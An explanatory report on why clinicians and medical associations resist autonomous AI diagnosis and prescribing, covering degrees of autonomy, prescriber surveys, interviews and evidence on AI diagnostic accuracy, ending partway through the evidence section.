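# Why clinicians refuse autonomous AI diagnosis and prescribing, and where the line between diagnosis and treatment should sit

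## What does it mean for an AI system to diagnose or prescribe on its own?

An AI system diagnoses or prescribes on its own when it makes a clinical decision that a doctor, nurse or pharmacist would otherwise make. Diagnosis is autonomous when the system issues a diagnosis and people or other software act on it without a clinician reviewing that patient's case. Prescribing is agent-driven when an AI agent selects a drug and issues the prescription before any clinician has approved it. An AI agent is software that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as medical records and pharmacy orders. Decision support, in which software informs or advises a clinician who then decides, is an older and much more common use of AI in medicine.

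Medicines can injure patients, who can seldom judge alone whether a drug suits their illness. Governments therefore reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, whom a board can discipline and a court can hold liable. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that American laws of this kind go back more than a century. These professionals are not all doctors, and *Clinical management protocols for community pharmacist-led management of urinary tract infections* gathers protocols for pharmacists from Britain, Australia, Canada and the United States. Software is now being tested in the same role. Utah has approved a pilot in which an AI system writes initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*), and *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI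 in Oncology, 2026) mentions another new pilot there for refills.

### From symptom to prescription

Suppose a healthy 34-year-old woman messages an online health service because it has burned all day when she urinates. Within ten minutes, an AI agent asks her some questions, concludes that she has cystitis, a bladder infection, and sends a prescription for an antibiotic to a pharmacy. A clinician would go through the same steps, often without noticing where one ends and the next begins.

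To diagnose cystitis, a clinician first asks about burning, frequency, urgency and pain above the pubic bone, then about anything that could change the diagnosis or treatment, such as fever, flank pain, pregnancy or earlier infections. A patient can report much of this on a form. *Proposed guidelines on the evaluation of non-antibiotic versus antibiotic agents* suggests selecting trial patients with a questionnaire called the Acute Cystitis Symptom Score. Its diagnostic part has 18 items: six on typical symptoms, four that help to tell cystitis from other conditions, three on quality of life and five on conditions that may affect therapy. A chat agent could ask all 18, but it could not press on the patient's back to check for tenderness over the kidney. According to *Clinical Characteristics, Microbiological Spectrum, Biomarkers, and Imaging Insights in Acute Pyelonephritis*, that tenderness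 is one of the signs that an infection has spread beyond the bladder, along with chills and a temperature above 37.7 °C. The patient's own report of her temperature can also mislead, because paracetamol can mask a fever and a woman who has taken it may truthfully type that she has none.

The clinician uses the answers to list the conditions that could explain them, which is called the differential diagnosis. Cystitis is first on this woman's list. But *Recurrent Urinary Tract Infections in Women* lists several conditions with overlapping symptoms, including overactive bladder and interstitial cystitis, which causes chronic pelvic pain without any infection. Some sexually transmitted infections also cause the same burning. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* treats the list as a probability distribution. Each condition starts with a probability based on how common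 it is and who the patient is, and every answer, examination finding or test result changes the probabilities. The typical error at this step is stopping at the first condition that fits.

The system must then decide which tests to order, if any. *Recurrent Urinary Tract Infections in Women* explains that symptoms alone can justify treating an isolated episode of cystitis, but guidelines call for a urine culture at every suspected episode of recurrent infection. An agent that never asks about earlier infections will therefore skip the culture that a woman with recurrent infections needs. Too much testing also does harm, because it can lead to treatment for women who carry bacteria in their urine without any symptoms. This treatment disturbs their normal bacteria and favours resistant strains.

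A diagnosis is an explanation of the patient's health problem, and settling on one means judging that the explanation is good enough to act on. Here the clinician has to decide that the infection is confined to the bladder. The serious error would be to mistake a kidney infection for cystitis.

Treatment is what the clinician then does about the problem, whether prescribing a drug, operating, giving advice or deciding to wait. Suppose the agent picks nitrofurantoin, a usual first choice for cystitis. The drug collects in the urine but doesn't reach a high enough level in kidney tissue to clear an infection there, so the treatment will fail if the diagnosis was wrong and she has a kidney infection. A drug can also be wrong for a correctly diagnosed illness, for instance because the bacteria resist it.

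Before ordering a drug, the clinician checks for contraindications, which are facts about the patient that make it unsafe for her. For nitrofurantoin, these include poor kidney function and late pregnancy. The check depends on the patient's record, and an online service may have no information about her except what she typed.

A prescription is an order that authorises a pharmacist to supply a named drug at a stated dose and quantity. An initial prescription is the first order of a drug for a patient's condition. A renewal, which news reports usually call a refill, is a further supply of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. This woman needs an initial prescription, so it can't rely on an earlier clinician's judgement. Errors at this step tend to be clerical, such as a misplaced decimal point or the wrong patient's file, but they reach the patient directly.

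Then someone has to follow up. A clinician tells her when to expect relief and which symptoms should bring her back, and changes the plan if the drug does not work. When symptoms persisted, the doctors interviewed for *U.S. primary care physician perceptions on barriers to providing guideline-driven care* offered patients either repeat tests or more antibiotics. If the agent closes the conversation once the order has gone out, nobody learns that she woke in the night with a fever.

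Claims about what AI can do in medicine often concern particular steps in this chain. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) describes an article by the former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel and colleagues, who argue that generative AI matches or beats doctors at five tasks: gathering information, diagnosing, selecting tests, prescribing treatments and managing chronic disease. John Whyte of the American Medical Association (AMA) replied that he does not consider simply performing a diagnostic test to be the practice of medicine. He was denying that doing one step well amounts to doing the doctor's job, without disputing the claim about AI's skill.

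### Treating before being sure

Clinicians can treat a patient before they are certain of the diagnosis. They gather information until they know enough to make a sensible decision, and sometimes the response to treatment gives them more evidence. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (National Academies, 2015) calls the provisional answer a working diagnosis. It may be one condition or a list, and the clinician should share it with the patient, along with how uncertain it is.

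How certain a diagnosis must be before treatment starts depends on how much the treatment would harm the patient if the diagnosis is wrong and how much delay would harm her if it is right. The treatment threshold is the probability of disease above which treating does more good than harm. It is fairly low for a short course of a familiar antibiotic and very high for chemotherapy.

Cystitis is a good example because its definition allows for doubt. *Urinary Tract Infections* summarises the 2025 guidelines of the Infectious Diseases Society of America, which define an uncomplicated infection as one that "appears confined to the bladder on initial evaluation", so a later evaluation may overturn that classification. In practice, the American doctors in the primary care study were looser still, and felt comfortable prescribing antibiotics when a urine test had found neither white cells nor bacteria,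 provided the symptoms fitted. Most of them also counted fever as a symptom of cystitis, although *Uncomplicated Urinary Tract Infections* notes that the society limits the uncomplicated kind to patients without fever. These interviews cannot establish how common such habits are, but they are a reason not to judge an AI agent against a doctor who always follows the guideline.

An AI agent that orders an antibiotic while the diagnosis is uncertain is doing what doctors do every day. But that uncertainty can be lost in chaining, which means passing a system's diagnosis straight into a treatment order with no human decision between them. A doctor who thinks a patient probably has cystitis can take the uncertainty into account when choosing the drug and telling the patient what to watch for. An automated chain can do this only if its designers have built each later step to receive the uncertainty,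 and an order form that holds a single diagnosis has nowhere to record it.

### Degrees of autonomy

"On its own" can describe very different arrangements. The same woman, with the same symptoms, could meet any of the following.

| Degree | What the agent does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Collects her answers and displays them beside the guideline | Makes the diagnosis, chooses the drug and writes the order |
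| Advice | Reports that cystitis is likely and suggests nitrofurantoin | Weighs the suggestion and writes the order, or declines to |
| Action after approval | Prepares the complete order and holds it | Checks her case, then releases or cancels the order |
| Action with later review | Sends the order to the pharmacy at once | Checks her case afterwards, perhaps the next morning |
| Action without case review | Sends the order and closes the case unless an answer triggers a handover | Monitors results across many patients and sees her case only after a handover |

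Clinician review means that a licensed clinician checks an individual AI decision, before or after it takes effect. The timing matters to the patient because a doctor who disagrees the next morning can stop the course but cannot take back the first dose. Prescribing therefore counts as agent-driven once the system acts before a clinician reviews its decision. The handover in the table's last row is escalation, in which the system stops and passes the case to a clinician, as it should if the patient types that her back aches and she is shivering.

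People already commonly act first and get approval later. *Qualitative study on shared decision making in cystitis management in general practice* describes how an assistant in Dutch general practice asks about symptoms and risk factors and tests the urine. If the patient is a healthy woman who is not pregnant and has no sign of wider infection, the assistant may start the antibiotic immediately, and the GP approves it later. The assistant can ask the practice's GP, which an online agent may not be able to do, but the order of events is the same.

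Official and academic scales divide the range of AI autonomy at different points. *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), from PHTI, an American institute that assesses health technology, uses blood pressure treatment as its example. At the lowest level, a device displays readings. At the next, software recommends a change of medication and a clinician must approve it. Above that, software tells patients to change their dose under an approved algorithm, and clinicians step in only when a reading crosses a safety limit. At the top level, which PHTI still called hypothetical in February 2026, software starts and adjusts prescriptions with no clinician overseeing it. This last step both removes oversight and lets the software start drugs as well as adjust them, so the scale doesn't show which change a clinician who rejects the top level objects to.

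The meaning of "autonomous" is just as unsettled. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which guides the wording of the codes American doctors use to bill for services, applies the word to software that interprets data and reaches conclusions without a physician taking part at that moment. At Level I, a physician must still accept or reject each recommendation, so an agent that only advised the woman's doctor could qualify. At Level II, the software gives the physician a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens. The woman's order might go out in thirty minutes unless a doctor cancelled it, so a doctor's failure to respond, even while asleep, would in effect count as approval. At Level III, the software starts treatment automatically, and physicians oversee its performance, typically over many interventions. A doctor might readily accept Level I software but refuse Level III, although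 *Appendix S* calls both autonomous.

Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, use a different test. They count a diagnostic agent as autonomous if it analyses a patient's data without needing a clinician at the time, its output is meant to lead to action, and no human has to review the output before that action. Optional review does not count, so if the service employs a doctor who may look at each order but does not on busy nights, the woman has had an autonomous diagnosis by this test.

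Autonomy can also vary from one step to the next. The service could let its agent take the history alone, have a nurse confirm the diagnosis and require a doctor's signature on the order. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) reserves its highest level for agents that run a whole clinical workflow with minimal oversight, and finds that no current system fully reaches it. Software well below that level can still make a consequential decision unsupervised.

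The term "agent" causes similar confusion. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, identify four parts: planning, action, reflection and memory. For the woman, these might mean deciding which questions to ask, querying her pharmacy record, noticing that she never answered the question about pregnancy, and recalling last spring's infection. They distinguish recommending an action from executing it, and require clinicians' explicit approval for high-stakes decisions. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a survey of clinicians, also describes an agent as something that designs workflows and uses tools, but asks respondents whether they would support agents prescribing without clinician sign-off. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and other specialists in the United States in late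 2025 and found no shared meaning for "agentic". The systems sold under that name worked under near-total human oversight. A clinician who rejects "AI agents" may therefore be rejecting something very different from what a vendor is offering.

A system's risk depends on more than how independently it acts. In August 2026 the FDA, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, published a discussion paper on generative AI that proposes two axes of risk. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the first runs from information that directs no action, to information that does, to action under a clinician's supervision, to fully autonomous action. The second measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, relays two of the agency's examples: autonomously prescribing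 antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks as less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The woman with cystitis seems close to the strep patient, except that her diagnosis rests on ten minutes of typed answers to the same agent that orders the drug, while the strep diagnosis is confirmed before the software prescribes.

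## What will clinicians accept, and what reasons do they give for refusing the rest?

Most American clinicians accept AI that summarises, drafts and advises, but refuse AI that prescribes without their signature. The only sizeable exception is renewing low-risk drugs. The most direct evidence comes from *The Clinician's Veto*, a survey of 136 US prescribers. Three-quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. 86% already used AI in their work, and 83% were at least somewhat familiar with AI agents.

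### What prescribers would allow

The researchers asked about AI prescribing without clinician sign-off for initial prescriptions and renewals, low-risk and high-risk drugs, and patients with and without complex medical problems. For initial prescriptions of any drug and renewals of high-risk drugs, support was at most 5% and opposition exceeded 83%. For renewals of low-risk drugs, 23.5% supported it for patients without complex medical problems and 14% for patients with them.

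Almost none of these clinicians would let an agent write the initial prescription for a healthy woman with cystitis who needs a few days of nitrofurantoin, which is about as simple as prescribing gets. Several times as many would let it renew a low-risk drug, so the danger of the drug can't be their only concern. An initial prescription, unlike a renewal, may not rest on a clinician's diagnosis and choice of drug. However, the questionnaire did not define "low-risk", so respondents may have had quite different drugs in mind.

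The researchers then described an agent with a calibrated escalation mechanism, which halts and passes the case to a clinician whenever its confidence falls below a set threshold. They asked clinicians how much this would affect their willingness to let AI agents prescribe, and 67.4% chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit it without the mechanism. This doesn't show that they would permit it with the mechanism, because the scale had no answer for someone who would refuse either way. A clinician who objects to all AI prescribing would probably have picked the strongest answer too, since the weakest was that they would permit it even without escalation. The researchers conclude that clinicians did not broadly endorse autonomous prescribing even with calibration.

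Respondents also rated the safety of two escalating agents, one calibrated and one uncalibrated, relative to an agent that never escalates. On a five-point scale where 3 meant equally safe, the calibrated agent averaged 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06. Respondents evidently thought that escalation based on unreliable confidence is worse than none, perhaps because it gives false reassurance. They disagreed on who should set the threshold, with 59.5% choosing a regulator, an independent clinical board or a body with several kinds of member, and only 5.3% choosing the AI company.

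Clinicians wanted different information after an escalation depending on why the agent was unsure. When several drugs were defensible and the evidence did not favour one, 71% wanted a summary of the options with the agent's confidence in each. When the agent's training data contained few similar patients, only 36.9% wanted that summary, and a plurality of 46.9% wanted the patient's clinical data with no suggestion. The researchers recommend withholding the suggestion in the second case because automation bias could lead a clinician to follow advice that has no sound basis.

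### Whom prescribers would blame

In all of the survey's scenarios about blame, an AI agent issues an initial prescription and the patient then has a serious adverse drug reaction. Respondents rated how responsible each of five parties was, from 0 to 5: the company that developed the agent, the regulator that cleared it, the health system that deployed it, the patient's clinician, and the patient, who had consented to its use.

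| The agent's confidence | What happened before the reaction | How respondents shared the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The agent neither reported its confidence nor escalated | More to the organisations than to the individuals |
| High | The agent neither reported its confidence nor escalated | More to the organisations; the AI company's score was 0.29 points higher than with the unsure agent |
| Low | The agent reported its confidence and escalated; the clinician agreed and recorded why | More to the organisations, but by a smaller margin |
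| High | The agent reported its confidence and escalated; the clinician agreed and recorded why | More to the organisations; the clinician's score was 0.16 points lower than with the unsure agent |

The main comparison is between the average blame respondents assigned to the three organisations and the average they assigned to the clinician and patient together. Respondents blamed the patient least in every scenario, which lowers the second average, so the result cannot show that they blamed clinicians less than companies. According to the caption of the paper's chart, cases in which the agent escalates are an exception to the pattern.

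*The Clinician's Veto* also concludes that clinicians accept more responsibility when an agent tells them how unsure it is. The evidence for this is thin. It includes a difference of 0.16 points on a scale of 0 to 5, from an exploratory test with no correction for multiple comparisons. In both of the escalated scenarios, a clinician had also reviewed the case and agreed with the prescription, which alone would increase the clinician's share of the blame, whatever the agent had disclosed. The clinicians did not think that a patient who agrees to be treated by an AI agent takes on much of the responsibility for its mistakes. This finding is more secure, since it held in all four scenarios.

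### What they said in their own words

The last question asked for anything researchers were neglecting about AI prescribing, and 67 respondents answered. Their comments were more mixed than the earlier results suggest, with 39.1% positive and 37.5% negative. The researchers grouped the concerns into five themes: liability, the systems' lack of ability, patient safety, administrative and regulatory scope, and lack of trust.

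Respondents were most concerned about liability. They expected to be blamed by default for an AI system's mistakes, and one wrote that if clinicians were to be held responsible at all, "I would never want to use AI." Another wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated."

The clinicians doubted that AI agents could match clinical judgement. They mentioned invented facts, poor handling of doses and drug interactions, and a failure to notice things like body language. One would have little confidence in any decision based on medical records alone because they are often incomplete or out of date, an objection that would apply even to a system that reasoned perfectly.

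The comments on patient safety ranged from bias to misuse by "bad actors". The most specific one was about renewals, the task respondents were most willing to give up. Renewal requests show a clinician how often a patient is being seen and when the next appointment is due. If renewals are automated, the clinician loses that prompt.

In comments on administrative and regulatory scope, clinicians asked for more safeguards and suggested confining AI to paperwork. One thought prescribing was the wrong place to try to save clinicians' time. In comments about trust, respondents worried about haste and feared that drug companies, AI companies or political movements would control the software and steer its recommendations. Some rejected the whole idea ("AI agents have NO ROLE in medicine").

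Most of the survey's respondents came from a single university-associated hospital system, although the researchers recruited through email lists at several institutions. The researchers think their results probably lean negative because people with strong views are more likely to answer a survey on a divisive subject. This bias could account for some of the opposition, but it would have to be enormous to turn majority support for initial prescribing into the 5% or less that they found.

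A much larger survey confirms that this refusal does not come from a general dislike of AI. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 American physicians in January and February. Of these, 72% used AI for at least one purpose in their practice, up from 38% in 2023, and 76% thought it gave them an advantage in caring for patients. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%), while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. The published findings mainly cover tools that doctors or patients use, so they include no figure to compare with the 5%.

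These results do support the smaller survey's finding about liability. When physicians ranked seven regulatory actions that would make them trust and adopt AI, clear liability rules came first on average, ahead of monitoring after release and stronger oversight by bodies such as the FDA. Many physicians also worried about the loss of skills, with 70% concerned about medical students and residents and 28% about themselves.

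### Why specialists in the field keep a doctor in charge

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues asked at greater length why AI systems do not act alone in medicine. They interviewed 20 people with first-hand experience of AI in healthcare, including AI researchers, doctoral students in data science, the head of a start-up, a strategy consultant and a researcher at a federal health agency. Only a handful were clinicians, among them a nurse practitioner, a physician who researches AI and a fellow in clinical informatics. The interviews therefore show what people who build and study these systems think, and the researchers acknowledge that they heard too little from front-line clinicians who seldom use AI.

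Several interviewees said that humans oversee nearly everything current systems do because the systems are unreliable. A professor of medicine described asking a group of cooperating AI agents which clinical trials a particular patient could join, and getting sometimes four trials and sometimes none. Another interviewee said that leaving something out, such as the number of milligrams in a drug order, can be as dangerous as making something up. The start-up's chief executive said that clinicians want a system that behaves the same way every time, and that society has no framework for letting "something that's sometimes wrong" operate where the stakes are high.

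Testing was another obstacle. The professor said that the field did not yet know which measures matter, or whether to judge each agent or the whole system. A researcher in medical imaging complained that public datasets leave out unusual patients, so a system trained on them can fail badly in real practice. The physician-researcher thought that removing humans would require serious evaluation, which nobody had yet done and which would be extremely difficult with several agents working together. Without such tests, clinicians have little reason to trust a system, so they keep checking its work, and nobody learns how it would perform unsupervised.

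Another reason is legal liability. A professor of biomedical engineering said that a surgeon may distrust an AI tool because surgeons are "on the hook" for the result. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues conclude that existing accountability and liability arrangements keep AI out of autonomous diagnosis as much as its technical weaknesses do.

One interviewee said, "I don't think we're ever going to want to automate diagnosis", or have agents go from diagnosing a patient to prescribing a medicine. She was a doctoral student in biomedical data science, so her remark should not be taken as the view of practising doctors. Others said it depended on the setting. The professor of medicine thought a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where a follow-up visit allows a correction, but not in an emergency room, where decisions are often irreversible.

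These interviews took place between August and December 2025, and parts of them are now out of date. Several participants knew of no system that made clinical judgements by itself. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot that authorised autonomous prescription renewals, which its medical licensing board soon asked the state to suspend (Hooper Lundy, 2026). Better models may also resolve the complaints about inconsistent answers, which describe the systems of 2025, but they would not change who is liable when a model fails.

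### Doctors in other countries, and doctors in favour

German doctors give similar reasons. Grosser (2026), in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, reports interviews with seven hospital physicians who had used an AI system that helps choose antibiotics for sepsis. All seven said that AI should not replace physicians as clinical decision-makers. Some gave a legal reason, and one said that "the doctor must be liable for their decisions." Another doubted that AI could set priorities among emergency patients, because it works only from numbers and doesn't see the patient. Most did not expect AI to reduce their clinical autonomy, but some worried that savings from AI would put doctors under pressure to cut costs, and one imagined health insurers urging doctors to follow the AI's advice.

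These interviews, held in the summer of 2024, were meant mainly to test a set of questions, and seven people from two hospitals cannot represent a country. But *Physicians’ attitudes and acceptance towards artificial intelligence in medical care*, based on German focus groups, describes much the same outlook. Most participants wanted experts and regulators to supervise AI systems, and some wanted developers to build and finance them without a profit motive. Respondents in *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine* raised a different legal worry, that doctors might avoid disagreeing with an AI suggestion for fear of the legal consequences of being wrong.

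Chinese doctors seem far more willing to accept AI prescribing. *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed physicians in 14 provinces between May and September 2025 and analysed 2,708 responses. Some 78% expected to be ready within five years to adopt AI that prescribes drugs. Only 1.7% could think of no suitable setting for its first use. The most popular settings were treatment covered by standard guidelines (74%) and decisions about whether to continue a current therapy (55%).

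The gap between 78% and 5% arises partly because the two surveys asked different questions. The American researchers asked whether agents should prescribe without sign-off, while the Chinese researchers asked about readiness for AI prescribing in the next few years, which could leave the doctor with the final say. When the Chinese researchers made respondents choose between their own autonomy and an AI model's clinical efficacy, 66% chose autonomy. Zhang and colleagues infer that most Chinese physicians prefer a system that leaves prescriptions to the doctor's discretion. If so, majorities in both countries want to keep control of the decision. Both groups were also relatively comfortable with AI continuing an existing treatment.

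Some difference probably remains, since a third of the Chinese doctors put efficacy first. The researchers sorted respondents into two groups of about equal size, and doctors who used medical AI heavily had about three times the odds of other doctors of being in the more optimistic group. Using AI may make doctors more optimistic, or optimistic doctors may use it more. In the American survey, familiarity with AI made no clear difference to the main results, although the subgroups were small. Zhang and colleagues also have a stake in the subject, because they had earlier tested their own prescribing system on transplant patients. Doctors in that test could override the system's choice.

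A few prominent physicians argue for going further. Axios reports that Zeke Emanuel, an oncologist by training, and his co-authors think keeping humans in the loop may make care worse. They expect that by 2030 autonomous AI will be better than doctors and ready for use in at least some kinds of medical work that rely on reasoning. They add that doctors' skills may decline as they come to depend on AI. If so, comparing an AI system with today's doctors would understate its advantage over future doctors. Yet they also call for urgent work on liability, regulation and payment, so they share some of their opponents' concerns.

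Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press (2026) that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. He and other experts do not oppose AI prescribing, but they think it should have to meet standards as rigorous as the years of testing and training that doctors go through.

### What the medical associations want

The AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to emphasise that AI should assist doctors, as Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage* explains. According to Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, AMA delegates called in June 2026 for laws requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous AI, including AI for diagnosis and prescribing, to be part of a physician-led team and work at the direction of the treating physician.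 Developers would also have to provide auditable data showing that the AI is safe and effective.

"At the direction of" could still allow a doctor to have an agent renew blood pressure drugs under a written protocol and never look at the individual orders. The AMA largely ruled this out in a statement after the same meeting, saying that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. The delegates also asked for a study of proposals to license AI systems that perform clinical work. They had reason to take these proposals seriously, since a resolution from one of the AMA's sections cites a bill in Congress, H.R. 238, on allowing AI to prescribe drugs, and model legislation on autonomous AI from a Texas policy group.

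In August the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society, a non-profit that promotes digital health, published a framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026). It lists five lasting responsibilities of physicians: to preserve trust through human connection, exercise clinical judgement, lead changes in medical practice, oversee the responsible use of technology, and advance the profession. The stated aim "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today," and some work could pass to other staff, patients or technology. But the framework names no task that AI may do alone, and gives physicians a central role in deciding which tasks those might be.

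The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents internal medicine specialists, also said that AI should not replace physicians' decisions (ACP, 2024). Its 2026 ethics paper allows a small exception. The ACP wants autonomous AI to be rare, limited to low-risk, low-complexity decisions, and always able to bring in a clinician, according to a summary by epocrates (*ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care*, 2026). The woman with cystitis might qualify if her online service had a doctor on call, but the system would first have to establish that her case was simple.

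In a June letter to Utah's medical licensing board, ACP (2026) set out what it would need before accepting autonomous prescription renewals. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence from varied clinical settings, and did not consider high rates of agreement with doctors sufficient. It also wanted researchers to find out whether the system misses significant problems, wrongly refuses renewals or treats some groups of patients worse than others. ACP opposes any move to autonomous renewals until such evidence exists.

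One of the college's conditions is evidence that autonomous renewals are safe and effective, accompanied by "appropriate physician oversight," but the meaning of oversight is unclear. A company could meet the condition if oversight means monitoring results and handling escalations. But if a physician must approve each renewal, no autonomous system could meet it, however good the evidence. Earlier in the letter, the college expresses concern about renewals that no physician reviews at the time, which suggests the stricter meaning.

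### Four kinds of reason

Clinicians and their associations give four kinds of reasons: clinical, accountability, relationship with the patient, and self-interest or professional control. The same person often has several at once, but separating them is useful because evidence that would answer one may have no bearing on another.

Clinical reasons are predictions that patients will be harmed by wrong doses, missed interactions, poor records or doctors losing the skills they need to catch a machine's errors. The ACP's letter objects on these grounds even to renewals, because deciding whether a drug is still suitable may involve considering new symptoms, laboratory results, side effects, other illnesses and whether the patient has been taking it. A request for more tablets can also be the first sign that an illness is getting worse. Good trials could confirm or refute such predictions. A clinician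 who has only clinical reasons should change position if an agent proves safer than the care patients now receive.

Accountability reasons concern who must answer for the result. Many clinicians fear being held liable for someone else's mistake, and a law that made developers or health systems liable could largely remove that fear. Others believe that a harmed patient is owed an explanation from a person who made the decision. Insurance would compensate the patient but wouldn't provide that explanation. The surveys can't distinguish the two concerns, because a clinician with either would ask for clearer liability rules.

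Some clinicians say care includes a relationship that only another person can give. The ACP argues in its ethics paper that AI cannot appreciate a patient's values over time or form a therapeutic alliance (the working bond between clinician and patient), according to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026). One of the German doctors gave the example of end-of-life decisions, saying a human can see what the patient and family need at that moment. The argument is strong for those decisions but much weaker for repeat prescriptions for blood pressure tablets, which many patients receive without speaking to a doctor.

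Patients' wishes matter a good deal here. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* reports a survey asking 524 American adults whom they would trust most with a complex diagnosis. About 63% chose a physician working without AI, 27% a physician who diagnoses first and then consults AI, and only 8% an AI system whose diagnosis a physician checks. This suggests the public is warier of AI than doctors are. But like the clinicians' survey, it records what people think in advance, and some may feel differently if the alternative to AI is a three-week wait.

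Clinicians seldom give the fourth kind of reason themselves, which is that an agent able to diagnose and prescribe would compete for the work they live on, work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Doctors' associations are openly concerned with professional boundaries. The AMA's framework is subtitled "An Enduring Scope of Practice", and the Digital Medicine Society's (2026) agenda for a joint meeting in May was to identify physicians' "non-delegable responsibilities" before anyone had decided what AI might do better. In the Chinese survey, two-thirds of physicians valued their autonomy above a model's efficacy. Taken literally, that means they would keep control even if their patients did worse as a result.

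Even the exception for low-risk renewals fits this account. Renewals are repetitive and bring in little money, so doctors have less reason to protect them than any other part of prescribing.

Clinicians have several good replies, the most basic being that a person's motives do not make a claim false. If an agent gets doses wrong, that is true even if the doctor who points it out has an income to protect.

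There is also evidence that self-interest is not the main cause. Most of the German doctors expected AI to have no meaningful effect on their income. In the AMA's survey, 70% of those asked about wellbeing and burnout thought AI could help by taking over some clinical tasks. Doctors intent on keeping all their work would be unlikely to welcome that. In *The Clinician's Veto*, support for low-risk renewals fell from 23.5% to 14% when the patient was medically complex. Concern for safety explains that drop better than a wish to protect income does.

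Professional control can also protect patients. A doctor who has the final say can refuse to use a cheaper treatment that a hospital or insurer prefers, and the Chinese doctors who valued their autonomy may have had this freedom in mind. Anyone who took control from doctors would have their own interests too. The companies that sell prescribing agents would gain from wider use, and some could have commercial ties to drug makers.

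These replies are convincing for individual clinicians but less convincing for the AMA, which requires proof of safety and, separately, a physician's direction. Under that policy, an agent proved safer than doctors would still have to work under a physician's direction.

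## Do the clinical objections hold up against the evidence?

The objection that AI reasons worse than doctors no longer holds for written cases, where the better systems match or beat general physicians. AI does invent facts and choose wrong drugs, but doctors have done no better in simulated consultations. The remaining objections concern poor information, the lack of a physical examination, follow-up and commercial influence. A more capable model would do much less to address these.

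### Reasoning

If AI reasoned worse than doctors, it would do worse on the same cases with the same information. Older models did worse than specialists. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* cites a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which AI models averaged 52.1% accuracy, about the same as non-expert physicians but 15.8 percentage points below experts.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found the opposite with a later model. The researchers randomly selected 76 patients from the emergency room of a Boston hospital and gave the text of their records to OpenAI's o1 model and two senior physicians. Each listed possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing which came from AI.

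| Point in the patient's stay | o1: correct or very close diagnosis | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by a doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than the better physician. By admission its lead had shrunk to two patients.

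The team also tested a preview version of o1 on written cases. On five cases about managing a patient, its median score was 89%, while doctors with ordinary reference tools had scored 34% in an earlier study. But the model did not list significantly more of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, and on six older diagnostic cases its lead could have been due to chance. OpenAI released the two models in September and December 2024, according to the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), so they are now about two years old.

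Experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* praised the study's methods but not the headlines about it. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey noted that o1 gave second opinions and did not manage any patient's care. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield wanted to know which patients the model got wrong. If its errors fell mostly on elderly people or those with unusual symptoms, good average performance would do little to help those patients.

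Google's AMIE, a system built for medical conversations, had to collect the information itself. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care physicians by text chat. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. The doctors weren't used to working by text chat, which probably lowered their scores for communication but can't fully explain the difference in diagnosis. When the researchers gave AMIE the doctors' conversations, it diagnosed about as accurately as it had from its own, and more accurately than the doctors had.

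Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator has a language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who objects to wasteful tests. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started with two or three sentences about the patient and had to request all other information. Running on OpenAI's o3 model, it diagnosed about 80% of cases correctly. Twenty-one general physicians, who tried only the 56 newest cases, averaged 19.9%.

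That fourfold gap exaggerates the system's advantage over ordinary medical care. The researchers barred the doctors from using search engines or other references, because the answers were online, and a general physician would normally send such patients to a specialist. None of the cases involved a healthy person or a trivial illness, so the study could not measure how often the system finds disease where there is none, which matters for an online service that treats cystitis. A peer-reviewed version followed in October 2026, and Revell (2026) reports a smaller lead in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, with the system more than twice as accurate as general physicians.

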